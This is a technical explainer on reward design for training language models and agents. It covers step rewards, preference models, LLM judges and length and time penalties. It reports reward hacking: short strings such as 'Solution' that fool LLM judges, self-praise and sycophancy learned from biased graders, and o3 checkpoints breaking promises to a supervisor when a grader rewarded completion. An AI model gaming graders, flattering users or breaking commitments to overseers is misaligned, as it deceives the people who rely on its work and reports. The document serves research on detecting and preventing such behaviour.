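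Apart from those penalties, a step in a successful attempt earns 1.5 if its stage passed and 0.5 if it didn't. A step in a failed attempt earns −0.8 or −1.2, so a failed attempt can't outscore a successful one, however many of its stages pass. But when every attempt in a group fails, subtracting the group average removes the shared −1 for failure and leaves the stage scores as the whole learning signal. The judge therefore has the most influence when there is no successful attempt to compare its verdicts with. The trained models beat their base models by an average of 9.89 percentage points on three benchmarks, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the stage rewards from that of the rest of the training.

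### When step rewards speed up learning

The best argument for step rewards is that without them, GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every attempt fails. *SpeechGym* (2026), which trains voice agents, adds 0.1 for each tool call that works and subtracts 0.1 for each that fails. Four failed attempts might then earn 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, and the algorithm can reinforce the one that got furthest.

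Grading steps can improve results greatly when the grader is accurate. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single AIME problem that it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding the correct answer raised this to 10.2%. When an LLM judge also gave credit for any of five intermediate results, success reached 92.2%. The researchers could build a reward this reliable only because they knew the problem in advance, and the model had little to gain from padding its solutions because only those five results earned partial credit. But partial credit did not always lead to a solution. When they used a version of the model first trained to avoid the correct answer, the average reward rose to about 0.6 while success stayed at zero.

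Gains on ordinary problem sets are smaller but still useful. When Cheng and colleagues used the minimum of the step scores, training took about 30% as many steps as with the correctness reward to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) scores each step by how much it changes another model's chance of reaching the correct answer, so a step that changes nothing should earn nothing. This made reinforcement learning six times as sample-efficient and 7% more accurate than using a learned grader of whole answers. *TRACE* (2026) rewards a tool-using agent for similar changes in value and reports earlier improvement and faster convergence. After Gao and colleagues bounded the total reward from their original grader, accuracy on MATH rose to 31.4%, compared with 30.6% using the correctness reward alone.

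Grading each step may improve training partly because it gives every turn some credit, even if it doesn't identify the right steps. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) took the reward that a tool-using agent received at the end of a task and divided it among the agent's turns in different ways, without adding any new information. Dividing it evenly worked better than concentrating it on the turns that a heuristic picked out as important. An even split of the final reward also gives every turn some credit, without a critic for the agent to exploit.

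## What happens when a preference model or an LLM judge grades the whole answer?

A critic that scores only the finished answer gives one reward per episode, so the agent can't collect more by repeating steps in a loop. Extra steps help only if they change the score. But the agent can still exploit the critic's mistakes by learning to write answers that the critic rates too highly.

### What a preference model learns

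A preference model r learns to score outputs from people's choices between pairs of them. Training minimises

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred output) − r(rejected output))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference in scores into the predicted probability that people prefer the first output. If the preferred output scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability is about 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

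The preference model's training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. That shift would matter if the agent earned a score at every step, but with one score per answer it doesn't change which answer scores highest.

The formula contains people's choices but not the quality of the outputs. A preference model can therefore give a bad output a high score because people were fooled when they made those choices, or because the network is inaccurate on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

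*Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 announcement of the method, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people comparing video clips couldn't judge depth well enough to notice, so a network that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the fake grasp too. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to see.

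### How the scores come apart during training

A preference model's mistakes matter more as training continues, because the policy moves towards whatever the model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid collecting new human judgments for every run, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's preferences, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

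They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, has the language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far the result had moved from the original language model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The change in the gold score closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

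The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. On both curves, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score can keep rising.

The formulas also give a rough estimate of how much extra optimisation would cancel the benefit. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain reaches zero at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Both figures are extrapolated from fitted curves, so they are not a safe guide to when a particular run will fail.

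Larger proxies and more preference data generally gave better gold scores. In these experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model.

The design isolates the proxy's errors by treating the gold model as correct. It can't reproduce the robot hand's fake grasp, because a gold model that judged depth as poorly as people did would also have given the grasp a high score.

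### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began to reverse it on April 28 for a related reason. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

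A thumbs-up for a flattering but wrong answer is mistaken approval, even when it accurately records that the user liked the answer. More ratings of the same kind would make the critic better at predicting what users like, but not at recognising bad advice.

OpenAI's pre-release checks also failed to stop the update. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and released it anyway. The comparison test was a poor safeguard because it, too, depended largely on what users liked.

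The account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI had changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish runs that removed one change at a time.

### One word that passes as a correct answer

An LLM judge needs no human ratings during training, but a policy can learn to fool it even on maths problems where the judge's prompt includes the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed this way. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while the KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently marked correct.

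The researchers then tested ten such responses on a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the equivalents of "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers submitted each one as the answer to questions from five datasets, three in mathematics and two on broader subjects. None of the responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

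The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate over all responses and datasets, and its highest rate for any single pair of response and dataset. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, which tests how well judges grade ordinary answers against a reference.

| Judge | Average false positives | Highest | Accuracy on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
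| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o judge ordinary answers with almost equal accuracy, but the Qwen model accepts empty answers more than four times as often. A designer who compared only their accuracy would miss this difference, because ordinary test sets consist of attempts to solve the problem. The difference matters in training because a policy can stop attempting the problem.

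Averages can also hide a serious weakness, because a policy needs only one response that works. General-Verifier, a model trained specially for grading, rejected most of the strings almost every time but accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems.

A policy gains from cheating roughly when the judge accepts the cheat more often than it accepts the policy's genuine attempts. On the MATH dataset, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted the one-word answer "Solution" 88.6% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted it 35.9% of the time. Under the Qwen judge, a policy whose genuine attempts earn approval on 60% of problems would gain by replacing them all with that word. Under GPT-4o, the same policy would lose, but one with a 30% approval rate would still gain. The incentive to cheat is therefore strongest on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

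A policy can also find these responses just by stopping early, because many real solutions begin with "Let's solve this problem step by step." When one short response in a group earns a reward that the longer ones don't, GRPO makes stopping early more likely.

A larger judge doesn't reliably help. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty responses but was nearly useless at grading real ones. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had the best balance, and false positives rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. For the 72-billion-parameter judge, this cut the average false-positive rate on one general dataset from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised it on grade-school maths from 87.6% to 95.5%. For the 7-billion-parameter judge, it raised the overall average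 from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt had a much clearer effect in mathematics. The larger judge then accepted none of the empty responses on grade-school maths and only 2.8% on MATH, down from 78.7%. Zhao and colleagues did not establish why. A capable judge that sees the question may solve the problem itself, find that its solution matches the reference, and overlook the response it was supposed to grade. Removing the question helped less on NaturalReasoning, a dataset of open questions, where the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Judges also often need to see an open question to grade the answer at all.

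Optimisation methods other than reinforcement learning can also find such errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference scores. In one version, it replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder as the best version. A test of the judge alone would have missed this fault, because the scores came from the software around it.

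### Rubrics and a bias that researchers can measure

Most open-ended tasks have no reference answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. A rising score is then hard to interpret, because the answers may be better or may just have more of the features that the judge rewards regardless of quality.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gets around this problem by adding a known bias to the judge. Under its model of a score as true quality plus bias and noise, the true quality is unknown in practice and several biases may be mixed together. The researchers therefore used two judges. One scored each answer against the rubric. The other checked only whether the answer had a particular feature, and the policy's reward was

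reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for health questions. Each run had one of four biases. The table gives the training step at which reward hacking began.

| Bias | Feature that earned the bonus | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
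|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Specific words | 116 | 91 |
| Tone | Phrases of blessing | No hacking | 68 |
| Format | A particular structure | 301 | No hacking |
| Self-praise | Explicit praise of the answer itself | 478 | 460 |

To date the onset of hacking, the researchers tracked the average gap between the reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the shortcut. The bonus is the only difference between the reward and the rubric score, so the gap is half the share of answers that have the feature. A gap of 0.4 means 80% of answers have it. The researchers set the onset at the first step where both quantities, after smoothing, had passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. The choice of thresholds hardly mattered for most runs, but for the format bias the possible onset ranged from step 301 to step 443.

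In the hacked runs, the reward kept rising after this point while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The policy usually first exploited features that already tended to accompany good answers. Two runs had no hacking, but the biases in those runs may still be harmful, because the policy might have found them with longer training.

Separate tests confirmed the damage. On a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7. Training without an added bias raised the score to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. The lexical and tone biases did less harm there, with scores of 44.4 and 43.2. Both were slightly above the untrained model's score, so a developer who checked only for improvement could have missed the problem.

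Another LLM-based evaluation could also fail to detect the exploitation. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct model trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, versus 8.5 for the model trained without a bias. The researchers suggest that some of the learned habits also raised the model's score with that evaluator.

Developers don't have a separate bias score for a real judge, so the researchers built a detection agent that received only the prompts, rubrics, answers, total scores and step numbers, which a training log might contain. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a possible shortcut, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down when it began to spread. Over the six hacked runs, the better version's estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of this error came from the format run, where the onset was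 uncertain. Two simpler monitors, which examined steps separately, detected hacking in only three of the six runs. Since all six runs contained hacking, this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

The added bias was simple, constant and worth a large bonus. This is the experiment's main advantage but also a limitation, because a real judge may have many weaker biases. The "clean" rubric score also came from an LLM judge, so it lacked the added bias but may have had others.

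Self-praise can also emerge without anyone adding a bonus for it. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small language model rate its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and used the ratings as rewards. In one of 60 runs, the model learned to describe its answer as "a full Band 10/10". In the other runs, it developed very different habits, including human-like claims about feelings and strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls this a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately, but it illustrates that the final behaviour can have little to do with the question when the critic has no fixed standard.

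### Do policies learn to aim at the grader?

In all these cases, the policy could have found the exploit by trial and error, without any concept of a grader. A policy that represents its grader might work out what the grader will probably accept and act on that, even in tasks where it has never earned a reward for cheating.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this "reward-seeking", which means reasoning about what would bring a high reward and acting accordingly, from reward hacking, which means taking unintended actions that bring a high reward. The boat that circled to collect points was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. A coding model that leaves the tests alone only because it expects a grader to catch any cheating is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. It behaves exactly as its developers want, so its behaviour during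 ordinary training can't reveal that it is reward-seeking.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite.
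2. It writes a matching collection with the two preferences swapped.
3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each collection.
4. They give both copies the same tasks and measure how much their behaviour differs.

The opposing authority is needed because a model that learns only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too, and change its behaviour to help them. The researchers used fine-tuning instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve such a prompt or recognise it as a test. The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model can't copy such behaviour from them.

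Most of the preferences concerned harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The measure was

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the style) − logit(rate when the other authority prefers it)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other authority.

The researchers tested four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a version trained for capabilities without safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so a general increase in sensitivity to the documents doesn't explain the result. The increase was clear on two of the four main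 evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its coding task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
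|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so the documents didn't make it much more dishonest. Its behavior changed greatly when it learned that the grader valued honesty, while the wishes of OpenAI's leadership had much less effect. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

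The method also gave sensible results on models with known training. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, although the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tested models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for another open model, Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than one trick.

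The main limitation is that the trend comes from a single training run of one model family. The tasks were mostly short, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. A fine-tuned model may also recall the documents' content when asked directly but fail to use it in a complex task. A negative result could therefore mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the beliefs had too little effect. The documents described an automated code grader, so the results don't show how a model behaves toward a preference model.

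*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a small replication, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The o3 trend therefore may not hold for all models, but the replication can't show which difference between the models or their training matters.

Reward-seeking could spread even if no grader rewarded it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple policy with GRPO on rewards that depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality. A separate trait became more common when it correlated positively with that quality and less common when it correlated negatively. If no action displayed the trait, its frequency couldn't change. By the same logic, if answers written after thinking about the grader tend to score higher, training will make such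 thinking more common.

More varied training might strengthen this effect. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets reinforcement from about 10 updates, while a strategy that works on all of them can get it from all 1,000. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread in training, which researchers can use to test such arguments.

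The prediction is awkward for developers because they usually add varied tasks to stop a model from relying on a narrow shortcut. A model that correctly predicts every grader would keep earning high rewards however many tasks they added. But solving each task as intended also works on every task if the graders are accurate, so variety alone doesn't determine which strategy a model learns. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise describes motivations of this kind as far from certain to arise. The o3 experiment can't settle the question because it compared stages of one run and did not vary the range of tasks.

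## Does charging for time solve it?

A time penalty subtracts a fixed amount c from the reward at every step. In the corridor, the critic gives 0.1 per approved step and the goal gives 1. With c = 0.05, each approved step is worth 0.05. Circling forever then returns 0.05 × 100 = 5, while walking five steps to the goal returns about 1.2, so the agent still circles. Finishing is better only when c exceeds about 0.09.

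A larger penalty causes a different problem if the agent can end the episode without reaching the goal. Suppose it can quit at any time for a reward of zero, and the goal is 30 steps away. With c = 0.15, each step costs a net 0.05, and walking to the goal returns

−0.05 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99²⁹) + 0.99²⁹ × 1 ≈ −1.30 + 0.75 = −0.55

Quitting immediately returns 0, so the best policy is to quit.

### Two bounds on the penalty

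The lower bound comes from the earlier condition for circling, G < rγ/(1 − γ), with the critic's payment r reduced to r − c. Finishing beats circling when

c > r − G(1 − γ)/γ

Finishing beats quitting when its return is positive:

(r − c)(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ⁻¹G > 0

Solving for c gives the upper bound:

c < r + Gγⁿ⁻¹(1 − γ)/(1 − γⁿ)

The lower bound doesn't depend on the distance n, but the upper bound falls as n grows. With the corridor's numbers, the usable range is:

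| Steps to the goal | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.296 |
| 30 | 0.090 | 0.129 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.106 |
| 300 | 0.090 | 0.1005 |

The range always includes c = r, which cancels the critic's reward and leaves only the task reward. So if the critic gives the same reward at every step, some penalty works at any distance. But long tasks leave little room for error. At 300 steps, setting c just 1% above r gives the agent a reason to quit. Without discounting (γ = 1), the range runs from r to r + G/n, so its width shrinks towards zero as tasks get longer.

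The range can vanish completely when the critic is more generous to a loop than to the route to the goal. If the loop earns q per step and the route earns r, finishing beats circling only when

c > r + (q − r)/γⁿ − G(1 − γ)/γ

Suppose the loop earns 0.2 and the route still earns 0.1. From five steps away, any penalty between about 0.195 and 0.296 works. From 30 steps away, no penalty works, because it would have to be above 0.225 to prevent circling and below 0.129 to prevent quitting.

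A training set with tasks of different lengths may have no single suitable penalty, even if each task has one. A five-step task whose loop earns 0.15 needs a penalty between about 0.142 and 0.296, while a 30-step task whose loop earns 0.1 needs one between 0.090 and 0.129, so no penalty suits both. A penalty can also become too small during training, because the policy may find loops that the critic scores higher than anything the designers saw when they chose c.

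### Quitting to escape the charge

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* includes a test of a time penalty almost in isolation. In one condition, agents received a reward of log 0.5, or about −0.69, at every step, whatever they did. Although this penalty was their only feedback, they reached the goal every time in an empty room where nothing else ended the episode.

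The agents did worse when they could end the episode without succeeding. In a task with four coloured doors, opening any door ended the episode, but only the red one counted as success. The agents tended to head for the nearest door, and 38% of attempts succeeded. Another task required them to open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red one was still closed. None of their attempts succeeded. They also succeeded in only 25% of attempts in a room where they had to fetch a key before they could reach the goal. Reaching the goal was the only way to end that episode, but a constant penalty for time doesn't indicate that the key matters.

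Penalizing every time step does the most harm when the task is to keep going. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared reward formulas on six simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's level. The always-negative reward log D scored between 0 and 0.02 on four tasks, and about 1.1 and 0.9 on the other two. In those four tasks, a fall or a bad pose ends the episode, so the agent can avoid further penalties by falling early. The always-positive reward −log(1 − D) scored at least 0.91 on all six.

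Designers can remove the incentive to quit by continuing the per-step penalty after an unsuccessful exit. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave a robot arm −1 per step until it reached a target and nearly stopped moving. When the arm ran out of time, it received a reset penalty and moved to a new starting position, but the target stayed the same and the total kept accumulating. With a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, an arm that timed out three times and then succeeded in 25 steps had a return of −385. The total penalty no longer had an upper bound, because it stopped growing only when the arm reached the goal.

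In simulation, agents learned more slowly with this reward than with one based on distance to the target, but their final policies were better, reaching the target about three times as fast on an easy version of the task and twice as fast on a hard one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the time penalty, because the distance-based version also used fixed-length episodes and didn't require the arm to slow down.

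An agent can learn from a constant penalty per step only if it sometimes reaches the goal, since otherwise every step gets the same penalty whatever the agent does. The time limit affects how often it gets there. A long limit gives an untrained agent more time to find the goal, but a short one restarts it sooner when it gets stuck. Vasan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the limit, and chose limits that they expected to give at least 10 successes in the first 20,000 steps of untrained behaviour. With this approach, four real robots learned from camera images within two to three hours.

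### Length penalties and padded solutions

For a language model, the equivalent of a time penalty is a length penalty, which charges for each token, reasoning step or turn. Gao and colleagues examined two ways to adjust the scores from their process reward model. If rₖ is the score of step k and K is the number of steps, the adjusted scores are

length penalty: rₖ − k × c

length normalisation: rₖ/K

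They describe the penalty as constant, but their formula multiplies it by the step number, so the penalty grows with each step. In their test, the length penalty could still favour solutions padded with nonsense steps or copies of a middle step. With enough copies of the last sentence, both methods favoured the padded solution.

If the penalty is constant, an extra step raises the total whenever its score exceeds the penalty. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and a model adds ten copies of a closing sentence that scores 0.95. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the total rises from 1.1 to 5.6. A penalty of 0.96 would make each copy lower the total, but it would also exceed the score of every genuine step, so the model would raise its total by leaving out its working.

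Normalisation turns the sum into an average, so an extra step helps only if it scores above the average. Ten "ready" steps at 0.12 would lower the average in this example from 0.87 to 0.29, but the ten closing sentences would raise it to 0.93. The gain is limited because an average of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, while a correct answer earned 5 in Gao and colleagues' training runs. But they compared only the returns of ready-made solutions and reported no training runs with either method.

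### When the penalty cuts useful work

If a rule checks the final answer and no critic pays for individual steps, r is zero and even a tiny penalty makes padding unprofitable. The upper bound still matters, however. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of λ per token, an attempt is worth making only if

probability of success > λ × length

Difficult problems tend to fail this test first, since they combine a low chance of success with long solutions.

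*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports training a 1-billion-parameter model with λ = 0.005. Over 50 training steps, the average solution to grade-school maths problems shrank from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%, yet the average return rose from about 0.15 to 0.21. On a harder test, the original model answered 15.3% of problems correctly, using an average of 97.3 tokens. Its average return under the same reward would be about −0.33, so an empty answer would have scored higher.

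Reducing λ may not help under GRPO. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that subtracting a length penalty damaged performance at every strength they tried. The normalisation in GRPO helps to explain why. If every answer in a group is wrong, only their lengths distinguish them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ:

advantage = −(length − average length)/(standard deviation of length)

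The shortest wrong answer then gets the same encouragement whether λ is large or tiny. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model, gives a similar reason for leaving out this division, which is that it magnifies small differences in behaviour when all the attempts are equally correct.

Li and colleagues multiply the task reward by a length factor instead:

reward = task reward × 1/(1 + α × length/average length)

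A wrong answer earns zero at any length, so shortening it doesn't increase the reward. On AIME problems from 2024, this method reached 44.0% accuracy with an average of 8,760 tokens, compared with 41.0% and 12,885 tokens for ordinary GRPO. A fixed limit of about 4,000 tokens reduced accuracy to 32.5%, but on an easier test it lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

Multiplication also helped when a preference model supplied the reward. Ordinary GRPO doubled the average response length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while training with the multiplied reward kept it at 1,178 and scored slightly higher. The method needs rewards that are never negative, because dividing a negative reward by a larger number would raise it and so favor long answers. Li and colleagues had converted the preference scores to values between 0 and 1 to make training more stable, so the scores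 met this condition.

Penalizing length only in correct answers doesn't always prevent a loss of accuracy. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, tested such a penalty on two small reasoning models. Compared with training without it, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 25.0% to 23.3% for one model and from 30.8% to 27.5% for the other. The losses on easy grade-school problems were larger, at 9 and 10 percentage points, because the models had cut those solutions to a few hundred tokens. The runs with and without the penalty used slightly different algorithms, so the penalty may not account for the whole difference.

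More space doesn't always help with the hardest problems either. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found that length mattered mainly for problems a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Accuracy on these peaked near the average length of the correct solutions. On problems the model almost never solved, accuracy stayed low at every length. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a length penalty, where the reward was correctness minus length as a share of the maximum. The model's answers got shorter at first, but later its wrong answers became longer and often incoherent. He, Zhou and colleagues suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

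Agents that work over several turns face a similar trade-off. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a continuous length penalty on an agent trained to judge code reduced the median number of turns from 10 to 7, but also reduced the success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%. The final design alternates periods with and without the penalty. Hard limits on turns can also hide what an agent has learned. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the gains from training shrank or reversed when agents had few turns, because trained agents had little advantage early in a task.

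Recent designs mostly try to charge less where long work may be necessary. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reduces the penalty for correct answers to problems that the model rarely solves, but always charges the full amount for answers that run out of space unfinished. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) penalises only the length above a budget, with a larger penalty on problems the model usually solves. *FrogNano* (2026), on a coding agent, gives failures zero and successes of n tokens a reward of

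1 if n ≤ N, otherwise 1 − α ln(n/N)

where N is a free allowance. Cursor's penalty likewise grows more slowly as the work gets longer:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1)/(k(1 − q))

Here x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the hundredth unit of work adds about a tenth as much penalty as the first. Cursor reports that the model learned efficient habits such as making several tool calls at once. This kind of curve would defend poorly against a critic that gives the same reward for every step, because an agent in a loop would eventually gain more reward from each step than the step added in penalty.

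### Charging only for wasted steps

Another option is to penalize repetition instead of time. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, subtract a fortieth of the success reward whenever an action produces an observation that the agent has already seen in that episode. In the corridor, a penalty like this would never apply to a straight walk, however long, so it could be large enough to stop circling without making the agent quit. The agent could still collect approval by visiting new places before finishing the task.

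The charge was tested on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, such as finding, cleaning and putting away a knife. After 100 training steps, 37.0% of the agent's steps repeated an earlier observation, compared with 59.3% for an otherwise identical agent without the charge. The agent with the charge also found the target object in 87.5% of episodes, compared with 76.6%. In rooms not seen during training, the gap widened to 85.9% against 64.8%. No critic rewarded the repeated steps in these experiments, so a charge of a fortieth of the success reward might be too small to offset one that did. The method also relies on repeated situations producing identical observations, which rarely happens with camera images or free-form replies.

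*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning, giving the largest penalties to steps that do little to make the correct answer more likely. Solutions became 64.3% shorter and accuracy rose by 5.7% relative to the untrained model, though some of that gain may come from the correctness reward.

### When a time penalty is enough

A plain time penalty is enough when the agent can stop it only by reaching the goal and does so often enough to learn. Designers can then make the penalty large enough to offset the reward from even the most rewarding loop. If the agent can quit, they need a critic whose rewards are steady and well measured, and tasks of similar length. If they can reliably check the final answer, penalizing time only on successful attempts removes the direct reward for giving up, but the penalty still has to be small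 enough not to discourage useful work.

Time penalties don't help when a judge accepts an empty or wrong answer. Even a reward that penalizes time only on successes would count that answer as a success.

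## Does it help to cap the reward, or to let the critic only punish?

A time penalty leaves the critic's scores as they are and adds a charge for every step. Clipping changes the scores themselves. The word covers three different operations, and one of them doesn't stop an agent from circling. (PPO has a "clipping" step too, but it limits how far one update can change the policy and has nothing to do with the reward.)

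### Three operations called clipping

- A per-step cap cuts each of the critic's rewards down to a chosen maximum.
- An episode cap stops the critic's payments once they reach a chosen total for the episode.
- A shifted cap subtracts a threshold η from every score and turns anything still above zero into zero, so the critic's reward is min(score − η, 0).

In the corridor, the critic gives 0.1 per sensible step, the goal gives 1 and is five steps away, and γ is 0.99.

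| Change to the critic's reward | Return from walking straight to the goal | Return from circling forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.45 | 10 |
| Per-step cap of 0.05 | 1.21 | 5 |
| Episode cap of 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.49 |
| Shifted cap with η = 0.1 | 0.96 | 0 |

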